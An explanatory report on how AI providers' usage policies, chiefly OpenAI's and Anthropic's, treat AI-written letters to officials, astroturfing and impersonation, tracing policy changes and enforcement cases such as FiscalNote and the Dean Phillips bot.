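# How AI model providers police grassroots lobbying and impersonation

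## How an AI-written letter reaches a public official

Grassroots lobbying means getting members of the public to press officials on a law, rule or decision. A trade group that wants to stop a bill can send its own lobbyist to the legislature, or ask several thousand people in the right districts to write to their representatives. Such letter campaigns are old and mostly lawful, and unions, churches, environmental groups and manufacturers all run them. They become astroturfing when the organiser makes a sponsored campaign look like independent public support. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes the usual method as recruiting individuals to send letters, often prewritten, that give a false appearance of grassroots feeling. Impersonation means presenting a message as coming from a real person or body that did not authorise it. Either practice can occur without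 the other, since an astroturf campaign can consist entirely of willing participants and an impersonator can work alone with no sponsor to hide.

Firms that sell advocacy software now use AI language models to write letters to public officials, with different wording for each supporter. The companies that develop the models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, set usage policies that limit by contract what customers may use the models for. Whether a letter breaks these rules can depend on who supplied its arguments, who paid for it, and whether the person named as its signer agreed to it, and these facts can seldom be determined from the text alone.

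### Why officials count letters

Officials have long treated the effort of writing to them as a sign that the writer cares. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", and that if AI brings the effort to zero, a mayor or senator can no longer tell what matters to people.

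Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, while committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, according to Noveck (2025) in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a House subcommittee. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy reports on a survey of 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. About 95 percent logged every letter and email, 89 percent tagged the issue, and only 65 percent noted which side the writer took. When staff summarised the mail for colleagues, 49 percent of offices listed only the "top" issues, ranked by volume. Only nine offices said they broke the mail down into support and opposition. The survey is more than a decade old, but it shows how the volume of mail can bring an issue to a legislator's attention.

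A letter that reaches an office may not change a vote. Staff from 26 offices, surveyed for LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, said they used letters to track rough sentiment, with database entries such as "Pro/Con H.R. X", and rarely to make policy. But staff give some letters more weight than others. In 2005 more than 300 congressional staffers answered questions for the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. Of these, 44 percent said individual postal letters would have "a lot" of influence on a member who had not yet decided, against 3 percent for identical form letters. Half believed that identical messages were sent without the constituents' knowledge or consent. These are staff members' impressions, and nobody measured votes. Legisletter, an advocacy software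 firm, still uses them in its marketing. On its sales page, *Government Relations*, the firm cites the 3 percent figure, warns that legislative offices recognise a form letter when 200 constituents send the same paragraph, and proposes varying the letters.

Federal agencies, by contrast, must publish a proposal before most rules take effect and invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, a procedure called notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant material in the comments, and courts expect it to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), by Marcum and Paine, who have both handled public comments in federal jobs, points out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many people wrote. Michael Herz, a law professor, draws a broader conclusion from the same feature of the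 law in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* (2020). He argues that a comment, unlike a vote, has value because of its content rather than who submitted it, so an agency that attends to content has little to fear from false names. An author at the Center for Progressive Reform argues instead that agencies should give mass comments more weight as expressions of public preference.

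The best data on what agencies do with comments lend Herz some support. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies and used AI models to match them to changes in the rules. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8 percent of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and from 26 percent of those matched to provisions they added. Human reviewers checked a sample of these labels and upheld 80 percent. Wording from a well-targeted comment can therefore end up in a rule, which gives lobbyists a reason to send good comments under sympathetic names. The study did not test whether the number of comments also sways agencies.

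Large comment totals attract press coverage, and they are growing. Marcum and Paine count an average of about 46,000 published rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov, the main federal portal, from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Large campaigns on a few proceedings account for much of the rise. Mass messages put more direct pressure on local boards, whose members vote on rules. One board in Southern California received about 20,000 emails of doubtful origin before a vote in 2025.

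### From the client to the inbox

Suppose a landlords' association wants to stop a state bill that caps late fees on rent. As the client, the association pays for the campaign and decides what to argue in the letters. It may know very little about how the letters are produced, particularly if it hires a public affairs consultant to choose the districts, the message for each audience and the software.

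That distance can obscure who is responsible for fraud. *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, a 2021 essay, describes a "grassroots for hire" industry in which companies pay specialists to generate public support, and argues that outsiders cannot prove or disprove what the paying company knew. The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* recounts that, after the false comments on net neutrality in 2017, New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies funding the campaign had direct knowledge of fraud.

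The consultant takes the job to a vendor, a firm that builds advocacy software on another company's AI model. If the consultant pays, the consultant is the vendor's client, and the vendor may never learn the association's name. Legisletter's *Letter Management* describes one vendor's process. A supporter fills in a form with a name, email address and street address, and either writes a message or starts from a template. The software checks the address, finds the right legislator, and combines AI personalisation with moderation. Legisletter's sales page adds an earlier step, where its AI reads a proposed regulation and suggests audiences the client had not thought of, with an angle for each.

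The vendor's software requests a letter through an API, the interface that connects a customer's program to the model. The request might contain the association's position, a few facts about the supporter and an instruction to sound like a worried small landlord. The model returns a letter. The provider is the company that develops the model, sells access to it and writes the usage policy. It can in principle see the request, the reply and the account that paid, but it ordinarily cannot see whether anyone sent the letter or whether the supporter agreed to it.

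Some vendors buy access to AI models through a cloud firm such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of directly from the provider. The vendor's account and billing are then with the cloud firm, so the provider may know less about the vendor and, depending on the arrangement, may not see its requests at all.

On the vendor's page, the supporter may or may not read the draft before clicking to approve it. The supporter is the signatory, meaning the person whose name appears on the letter, whether or not they agreed to it. A willing signatory knows her own opinion of late fees, but she may not know who is paying for the campaign or that four thousand other people have just approved drafts based on the same instruction.

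The public office receives only a name, an address, a text and some technical data about the transmission. Federal agencies have a few tools for handling comments. Many comments arrive through an API that Regulations.gov provides for bulk submission, which makes it easier to identify the organisation sending them. Some agencies use de-duplication software to group identical comments, and Spangher and colleagues count at least seven that report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Local bodies tend to have fewer tools. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the Southern California agency that received the 20,000 emails, told Planning Magazine that when a campaign pays a firm to submit comments on behalf of individuals, the result "can be difficult to verify".

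The vendor is the best informed of these parties because it has the instructions given to the model and the record of who clicked. It also usually knows who is paying, or at least which consultant is.

### Three kinds of concealment

People who object to AI-written letters may be objecting to any of three things, and the reasons against each are different.

One deception is hiding who paid for the campaign. The signatories can be real and their opinions sincere. *When Detection Fails*, a 2025 paper on machine-written social media posts, observes that an astroturf campaign can express real sentiment and still deceive, because the apparent crowd is inauthentic. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar practice on social media that they call "cyborg propaganda". A central hub issues a directive, an AI model turns it into thousands of individual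 messages, and verified people post them from their own accounts. They describe the identity as "authentic" and the articulation as "synthetic". The audience cannot see the central direction. Older campaigns could be recognised by their repeated text, but a model removes that clue at almost no cost. Kunst and colleagues also consider a more favourable interpretation, in which such tools let ordinary citizens pool their influence against elites who already have plenty. That defence is much stronger if the citizens know who runs the hub.

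Another is using a person's name without consent. This misleads the office about who holds the opinion, and it wrongs the person named, who may hold the opposite one. Herz prefers the term "malattributed" for such comments, which he says the legal scholar Cynthia Farina coined. He rejects "fake" because the comment does express somebody's position, and "fraudulent" because it assumes a legal conclusion. Using someone's name this way does not require AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a federal proposal on retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people. The article does not establish how anyone wrote the comments.

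The last of the three is hiding that a machine wrote the text. On its own this is the mildest, since people have always had help with their letters from relatives, interest groups and paid writers. But using a machine removes the effort that Cabaldon wants to see, and it can change what the letter argues. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, the newest of them GPT-5, to comment on real proposed rules, and only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that any human commenter had made. For GPT-5 mini, 60.3 percent of claims concerned procedure, compared with 15.7 percent of human claims, and 0.8 percent were arguments from experience, compared with 5.8 percent. The models worked from the proposal without a person's own notes, so the result is weak evidence about somebody who dictates her points first. It is more relevant to a tool that starts with a position and a name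 and has to invent the rest.

The standard American vocabulary cuts the subject up differently. It comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. A report that it commissioned, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), sorted troublesome comments into three types, and ACUS adopted definitions of them two weeks later in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021):

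- Mass comments arrive in large volumes from members of the public, and include organised submissions of identical or substantively identical text.
- Computer-generated comments have substantive content that software, rather than a human, produced.
- Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them.

ACUS treated mass comments as a workload problem and said explicitly that wide participation was not itself a fault. It recommended software to group the duplicates. ACUS was more concerned about computer-generated comments, because agencies struggle to recognise them and the law invites comments from "interested persons", which a program is not. It advised agencies to flag them where feasible. Falsely attributed comments may expose the sender to prosecution, and ACUS wanted agencies to let the people named ask for removal or anonymity. The net neutrality docket contained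 all three kinds of comment.

None of the three types is defined by who paid for the comments. An agency could follow all of ACUS's recommendations and still not learn that one company had financed half the letters in its docket. The classification also dates from before fluent text became easy to generate. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), by the scholars who wrote the 2021 report, concluded that such comments were not "a crisis for the regulatory state at this time", but it was published in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. ACUS has since returned to the subject, and in October 2026 it asked the public how agencies should process comments.

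### The four test letters

Four example letters let us compare rules that describe similar conduct in different words. None of the letters mentions that software drafted it.

1. A resident states her own points, an AI tool drafts the letter and she sends it.
2. A vendor's tool writes a differently worded letter for each supporter, who approves it with a click. The letter names the sponsor.
3. The vendor's tool and the supporter's click are the same as in letter 2, but the campaign hides the sponsor.
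4. A letter goes out under the name of someone who never agreed to it.

Letter 1 is grassroots activity by almost anyone's standard, and ACUS's definition of a computer-generated comment arguably excludes it, since the substance is hers. Letters like it can still overwhelm an office. When a go-kart track in Sydney faced the loss of its lease in 2026, its supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the city council, where the previous record for one application was 800. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. Some services fall at the edge of the category. Planning Magazine mentions a British one that takes a resident's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review, so the resident no longer chooses each letter.

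The click in letter 2 is weak consent, though no weaker than a signature on a petition that the signer has skimmed. This letter is awkward because its wording varies from sender to sender. The report for ACUS defined a "mass comment campaign" by identical or nearly identical texts, and de-duplication software looks for the same thing. Spangher and colleagues likewise grouped near-identical comments before analysing them. Such filters can treat a thousand differently worded letters as a thousand separate opinions, even if each letter names the sponsor.

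Letter 3 is astroturfing and letter 4 is impersonation, but the body of either could match letter 2 word for word, apart from the sponsor's name. The model may receive the same request in each case. To tell letter 3 from letter 2, somebody has to know who is paying and check whether the letter discloses it. To identify letter 4, somebody has to ask the person named or check the vendor's record of a click, if there was one.

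## OpenAI's ban on lobbying and its action against two vendors

OpenAI's ban on lobbying is a single word in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their present form since 20 November 2026. The policies forbid customers to use the company's services "to manipulate or deceive people" and list the uses this covers. One line of the list covers "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The next covers "political campaigning, lobbying", election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting.

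OpenAI's rule appears to forbid honest lobbying as well as dishonest lobbying. It bans "any use for" the listed activities and covers deceit and impersonation on a separate line, so the word "lobbying" would add almost nothing if it meant only dishonest lobbying. A vendor might argue that only manipulative lobbying breaks the rule, because a sentence about manipulation and deception introduces the list, but that argument would be hard to win.

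Under a separate heading on privacy, OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness, such as a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A typed name at the end of a letter is arguably not a likeness, so the ban on impersonation is the better basis for acting against a letter sent in a stranger's name.

Customers who break the rules may lose access and can appeal. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to particular partners, sometimes with written terms. An advocacy vendor could ask for one, though the only example OpenAI gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

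### OpenAI defines campaigning but not lobbying

In the policy, OpenAI links the words "political campaigning" to a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, but doesn't link the word "lobbying". The article's subtitle mentions lobbying, but in the text OpenAI defines only campaigning, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. The limits apply to all users, including those who don't work for a campaign.

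OpenAI allows campaign staff to use its models to prepare internal memos, summarise polls and public records, analyse data and brainstorm slogans. They may also use a model to help draft a speech or script if a person will deliver it. OpenAI prohibits producing messages in bulk, automating outreach, choosing which individual should receive which message, running a chatbot for the public, and connecting the output to a distribution tool. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content or automates distribution". It gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled".

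The most important prohibition for AI-written letters is the one on individualised or segmented messages, which OpenAI applies "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". A vendor therefore cannot comply by adding an approval button. OpenAI does not distinguish here between a campaign worker who checks a batch of emails and a supporter who approves a letter in her own name, although the supporter has a much better claim to be the author.

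OpenAI also forbids "astroturfed activity", including "fake voter letters", "fake comments", and fake endorsements and testimonials. These are examples of campaign-related use, so a fake letter about a ballot measure plainly breaks the rule. The term "fake comments" less clearly includes comments on a proposed regulation, because another entry in the same list groups comments with posts and replies to messages, which suggests social media. This matters little in practice, since a comment submitted in a stranger's name would be impersonation anyway.

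The lack of a definition of "lobbying" matters more to a vendor that works on legislation. If the landlords' association were fighting a ballot measure to cap late fees, its vendor could read in some detail what OpenAI permits. But the cap is a bill, so the vendor has only the word "lobbying" to go on. In a narrow sense, lobbying means paid representatives approaching officials themselves, which would exclude letters from members of the public. A wider sense includes grassroots lobbying, perhaps with the same tolerance for small-scale, human-directed work that OpenAI extends to campaigns. In the widest sense, anyone who writes to a senator about a bill is lobbying. Comments on regulations are harder to classify, because the agency has asked for them and many people would not consider a response to be lobbying at all.

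OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated shortly before the American midterms, restates the ban on scaled messaging for candidates, parties and ballot measures but does not mention lobbying. The vendor can reasonably infer that OpenAI cares most about elections, but not that it permits a campaign against a bill.

### From app review to a universal policy

*Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, describes an early system in which each application needed OpenAI's approval before going live, and OpenAI decided case by case (Tingiris, 2021). When OpenAI opened its API to developers without a waiting list in November 2021, it prohibited content "attempting to influence the political process", which, read literally, covered even a single letter to a councillor (OpenAI, 2021).

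OpenAI gave up this advance check during 2022. According to the changelog at the foot of its policy, from October developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. The registration form from this period asked only for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes that demonstrated the main features. Even so, a firm selling letters to legislators would have had to show OpenAI what it was selling. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI ended registration and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". From then on, it had to work out a product's purpose from the requests the product sent, or learn of it from somebody else.

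The policy itself changed several times in the following year. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, simply listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" among disallowed uses. At the end of March, after an enquiry from the New York Times, OpenAI rewrote the entry. Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Look at the Political Policies of AI Tools*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, preserves the new text as it stood in June 2023. OpenAI now prohibited campaigning or lobbying by four means:

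- generating high volumes of campaign materials;
- generating campaign materials personalised to or targeted at specific demographics;
- building chatbots that inform people about campaigns, or that advocate or lobby;
- building products meant for campaigning or lobbying.

OpenAI's changelog skips from February 2023 to January 2024 and omits this revision. A vendor who relied on the changelog would miss the most detailed rule on lobbying OpenAI has published.

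Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools for campaigning and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". A developer quoted this on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, and asked about firms that write fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns at once. Such a firm might be a very large user even if each campaign's use is modest. The same question arises for an advocacy vendor with a hundred small clients. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that OpenAI had not defined "high volume".

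Sources disagree on whether the 2023 policy made an exception for grassroots campaigns. In August of that year, Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported one for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". The Bipartisan Policy Center's copy of the entry contains no such exception, and neither does the identical copy in *The Plot Twist* (2025), a paper on defeating the safeguards of AI models. Another part of the policy prohibited customers from faking grassroots support. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), a paper on a similar subject, summarises the policy and lists this as an example of astroturfing, under fraudulent or deceptive activity. The reported exception may come from OpenAI's dealings with FiscalNote, described below.

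On 10 January 2024 OpenAI divided the policy into three lists of rules, one for everybody, one for developers, and one for products offered in OpenAI's own store. Bai (2024) recorded the change in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for a project that tracks companies' terms. The ban on lobbying went into the rules for developers. *ARES* (2026), a paper on testing models for unsafe behaviour, reproduces part of those rules, in which "political campaigning or lobbying" appears a few lines above a ban on impersonating "another individual or organization".

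The 2024 wording kept only one of the four means from the year before, materials aimed at specific demographics, and introduced it with the word "including", which made the rule's scope ambiguous. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the clause to check how earlier researchers had decided whether a model's answer broke it. One of the test requests asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents. Writing them would seem to count as generating campaign materials, which OpenAI forbade, but on another reading the scripts broke the rule only if they were aimed at a particular group. A vendor's lawyer could have made the same argument about a generic letter on rent.

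The revision of 29 October 2025 removed that argument and replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all OpenAI products. The ban therefore again covered a resident typing into ChatGPT as well as a firm building on the API. The line on politics also took its current form, as a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows. OpenAI's summary of the latest changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions model training, child safety, national security and intermediaries, but not lobbying.

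### Why a letter-writing app needs no approval

Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties "directly access OpenAI models", has needed OpenAI's prior approval. This may at first seem to bring back advance review for advocacy vendors, but the clearest case is a company that resells access so that its customers can send the model whatever requests they like.

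OpenAI adds that the duty does not arise "solely because an application integrates OpenAI models to power its features or functionality". This describes the ordinary advocacy vendor, whose own software composes each request. The supporter and the client use the vendor's product and don't deal with the model directly. The vendor is OpenAI's customer, so OpenAI can hold it to the usage policy.

The word "solely" limits the exemption. If a vendor gave its clients an open text box in which a consultant could ask the model for anything under the vendor's account, OpenAI might well regard that as direct access, though it has not explained where it would draw the line. A vendor that wants to avoid the approval process therefore has some reason to limit what clients can request through its forms.

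The clause therefore depends on how people reach the model, not what they use it for. A reseller must ask permission even if its customers only write software, but a firm that produces ten thousand letters to legislators need not. The lobbying ban still applies to that firm, but OpenAI does not have to review its product before it goes on sale.

### FiscalNote's press release

FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells political and legal data, owns VoterVoice, a platform that associations use to get their members to write to lawmakers. VoterVoice carried more than 371 million messages to elected officials in 2022. In April 2023 FiscalNote announced SmartCheck. While a customer wrote a campaign email, this feature would assess the subject line, length, links and any phrasing likely to trigger a spam filter, and then suggest changes. It used ChatGPT to rewrite the subject lines.

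FiscalNote pitched the product to "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". It promised to "enhance political participation", named political parties among its customers, and said the software would find the text most likely to produce "impact and action among individual policymakers". OpenAI had banned building products for lobbying only a few weeks earlier. It had also recently chosen FiscalNote as a "trusted partner" to supply legal and political data to ChatGPT.

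Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* (May 2023) reported that OpenAI told FiscalNote it could not advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote replied that it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the lines to "ensure clarity". Semafor called OpenAI's intervention the first known instance of the company policing how a customer advertised its technology.

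In the revised version of the press release now on its website, FiscalNote (2023) addresses "the advocacy industry", with no mention of lobbying. It also changed "political participation" to "grassroots participation" and removed the references to political parties and individual policymakers. An editor's note limits SmartCheck to "grassroots advocacy campaigns" and rules out using it to write to elected or appointed officials. FiscalNote kept the sentence about the 371 million messages.

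Semafor reported that OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck itself, and the only known changes were to wording. FiscalNote's note may describe a limit the software already had, a new one, or a condition of use. In grassroots lobbying, an organisation appeals to its supporters, who then write to officials. Under the note, ChatGPT could polish the appeal but could not write the letters. That distinction is workable, and it would rule out the vendor in the second test letter. However, OpenAI has never put it in its policy, which also forbade products built for lobbying purposes, so it is hard to see from the text alone why helping with the appeal was acceptable.

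### The Dean Phillips bot

In January 2024 Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had set up a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support him. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money to candidates. The committee hired Delphi, an AI start-up, to build a bot on OpenAI's models. The bot went online at Dean.Bot and talked to voters in an imitation of Phillips's voice. In the terms used here, OpenAI was the provider, Delphi the vendor and the super PAC the client.

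OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January. A spokesperson said the developer had been "knowingly violating" the API rules against political campaigning and against impersonating a person without consent, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. But Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed a committee supporting Phillips to make a clone of him, in a post quoted by Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). Delphi apologised to OpenAI and the super PAC, and changed its own terms to bar political organisations and individuals.

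OpenAI appears to have acted because of reporting by The Washington Post. The Post asked Krisiloff about OpenAI's restrictions, then published an article that pointed out the ban on political campaigning. OpenAI suspended the account later the same day. Krisiloff had already responded to the Post's questions by asking Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models in the bot, Spectrum News reported, but the bot stayed up until OpenAI cut off the account and Delphi disabled it. Krisiloff had once been chief of staff to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

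A message on the site said that the bot was an AI voice bot and might say things that were wrong. That disclosure might have helped under OpenAI's rules of February 2023, which allowed a product to simulate a living person with either explicit consent or a clear label of "simulated" or "parody". By January 2024 OpenAI required consent. Four days before the suspension, OpenAI (2024) had announced that it did not let builders create chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates. A disclaimer would presumably not justify sending a letter in the name of someone who had never agreed to sign it either.

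OpenAI had grounds for being stricter with Delphi than with FiscalNote, because Delphi's public chatbot imitated a candidate days before the New Hampshire primary, while FiscalNote's product rewrote subject lines. In both cases, OpenAI dealt with the vendor rather than its clients, and the conduct was public, either announced in a press release or visible on an open website. OpenAI would not have such public evidence about a vendor that sends letters to officials without publicising the model it uses. Neither action is a precedent for cutting off a vendor over letters on a bill or a regulation, since FiscalNote kept its access and Delphi's offence concerned an election.

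### The rule applied to the four letters

| Test letter | Relevant ban | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A resident's own points, drafted with AI | Lobbying, in its widest sense | Probably within the rules |
| 2. A vendor's varied letters, approved by click, sponsor named | Lobbying | Probably a breach |
| 3. The same letters, sponsor hidden | Lobbying and deceit | A breach |
| 4. A letter in the name of someone who never agreed | Impersonation and deceit | A breach |

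The first result depends on a charitable reading of OpenAI's ban, because read literally, the ban could cover the resident's letter. But OpenAI lets campaigns use its models for "everyday writing", and it would be strange to deny a citizen the same help.

If OpenAI's ban on lobbying covers grassroots lobbying, the vendor breaks it even if it names the sponsor. The supporter's click to approve the letter does not change this if OpenAI treats lobbying as it treats campaigning. The click does matter to impersonation. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which covers an agent that can carry out tasks for a user, describes impersonation as acting as a person or organisation "without consent or legal right". A supporter who approved the letter has consented at least to its wording.

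That guidance also forbids "concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". None of the four letters mentions that software drafted it, but this omission probably doesn't count as concealment. If it did, every user who sent an AI-drafted email through the agent without saying so would be in breach. A vendor that instructs the model to disguise its style would be at greater risk of breaching the rule.

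### OpenAI's reason for the ban, and the case against it

In January 2024 OpenAI said it was still learning how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion". Until it knew more, it would not let people build applications for political campaigning and lobbying. In its current help article, OpenAI gives a different reason, saying it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. It has also tied the ban on campaign messaging to the period in which people are working out norms for AI in politics. These are all reasons for a temporary measure, but OpenAI has set no date or test for ending it.

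These reasons also mainly concern voters. A legislator's office that receives four thousand individual letters has a different problem, because it may misjudge how many people care and how much. Some evidence suggests that officials do not easily screen such letters out. Researchers at Cornell University sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to more than 7,000 state legislators, who were "only slightly less likely" to answer the automated ones, Semafor reported. A reply does not show that a legislator's vote changed, but the result gives OpenAI a better argument for restricting bulk letters than the one it has published.

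People who work in politics object that the ban stops legitimate advocacy and draws arbitrary lines. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the Washington Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. His remarks appear in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), an extract from the Post's report, which also found that ChatGPT applied the rules unevenly. The complaint is stronger for lobbying. A tenants' union deceives nobody if it names itself in every letter and its members read what they sign. Unlike a wealthy trade group, it may also be unable to pay people to draft its members' letters.

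The ban can also affect researchers. For *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, Savoy (2024) used OpenAI's API to generate 740 imitation State of the Union addresses for six presidents and compare their style with the originals. The speeches were for analysis, and five of the six presidents had already left office. OpenAI emailed a warning that the requests broke its restrictions on "political campaigning or lobbying" and that it might suspend access if they did not stop within three days. It did not explain how it had noticed the requests. A year earlier, it had told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text related to elections or lobbying, though such a tool can recognise a political speech much more easily than a research project.

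The same limitation is the best argument for a broad ban. A provider that forbade only hidden sponsorship would have to find out who was paying for each letter, which may not be clear from the request. Anthropic nevertheless bases its rules on deception. OpenAI avoids that investigation by forbidding lobbying altogether, but its ban also restricts the tenants' union. That restriction would be easier to justify if the ban were equally effective against vendors who hide their work, but FiscalNote came to OpenAI's attention because it had used the word "lobbying" in a press release.

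## Anthropic's rules on deceptive advocacy, compared with other providers'

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also banned lobbying at first but has since dropped the ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, does not contain the words "lobbying" or "grassroots". An advocacy vendor may now build on Claude if it avoids certain kinds of deception, including hiding a campaign's sponsor and using people's names falsely.

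### From a ban on lobbying to a ban on deception

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, effective 15 September 2023, had one list of prohibitions for all users and another for businesses. The business list banned targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, and "political advocacy or lobbying", which Anthropic did not define. This covered a vendor selling letters addressed to legislators, but not a resident who asked Claude for help with a letter to her councillor. The general list banned presenting Claude's output as human-generated, producing "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews", and engaging in "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a term for networks of accounts that hide who runs them. Anthropic could therefore have acted against fake comments without any rule on lobbying.

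The next version took effect on 6 June 2024. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) said the company had "consistently prohibited" political lobbying and campaigning and was now defining them more clearly. The *Usage Policy* (2024) described lobbying as an attempt to "actively influence the decisions of government officials, legislators, or regulatory agencies" on policy. The definition covered direct communication with officials and campaigns to sway public opinion on specific legislation. A separate line forbade advocating for any political "issue or position".

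Anthropic also merged its two lists, which extended the ban on lobbying to private users, although Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. Read literally, the ban stopped a resident from using Claude to tell her senator what she thought of a bill. OpenAI leaves its ban undefined, so it can be read charitably as permitting such a message, but Anthropic's definition left little room for that reading.

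Anthropic gave up the broad ban in September 2025. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said the ban had seemed appropriate while the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown, and that it still took those risks seriously. But users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic narrowed it to uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". Six weeks later, OpenAI broadened its own lobbying ban, which had applied to developers, to cover all users.

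### The grassroots clause of September 2025

The September 2025 policy forbade users to "engage in political lobbying or grassroots advocacy using false or fabricated information". The same clause banned advocacy materials with "demonstrably false claims about facts, data, or events". By implication, Anthropic accepted truthful grassroots lobbying, and a vendor could point its clients to the clause.

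The clause covered only the truth of the argument, so a letter with accurate figures and a stolen name did not break it. That letter broke a separate rule against impersonation and fake personas "without consent or legal right". Anthropic also forbade political movements that misrepresented their "source, scale or nature", which fairly describes astroturfing.

Anthropic removed the grassroots clause in November 2026, but more general rules still cover most of its substance. They prohibit false or misleading information in political contexts, including about policies, and misleading information about laws and regulations. These rules omit the word "demonstrably", so the standard may be stricter. The vendor could be in breach if a letter on the late-fee bill quoted a true figure in a misleading way, even if nothing in the letter was provably false.

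In 2023 Anthropic included lobbying on a list of prohibited business uses. Its policy no longer explicitly names lobbying as a business. Anthropic now states that it does not exclude any industry or type of business as such, provided the customer follows the policy.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, explains that the company's rules on deception had been scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic gathered them into one section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers both political and commercial deception. It was responding partly to misuse described in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and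 fabricated news sites.

Anthropic also ended its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* on the day the policy took effect. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, that the elections section now concentrates on voter deception and election disruption. Anthropic calls the change a refocusing and notes that it has refined its political restrictions in every version. In 2025 it argued that blanket rules also stop legitimate work, and that argument applies to targeting too. For example, a tenants' union can write separate appeals for pensioners and students without deceiving anyone.

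The old ban did have a purpose, though. When each person receives a different appeal, outsiders can't easily compare them, and a campaign can tell two groups incompatible things. OpenAI still prohibits individualised messages in election campaigns. Anthropic has kept some limits on the data behind such messages. Users may not track a person's online activities or associations without consent, and they may not misuse private contact details. A union could probably tailor its appeals using what members told it when they joined, but tracking them online without consent to learn more would break the rules.

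The new policy came into force nine days after the American midterms of 3 November 2026, so the old ban on targeting applied throughout the campaign.

Some of Anthropic's figures support rules narrower than a blanket ban on political content, at least for ordinary users. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002 percent. A blanket ban would burden many users to stop a small number of requests. The figures are weak evidence about advocacy vendors, because their software reaches Claude through the API.

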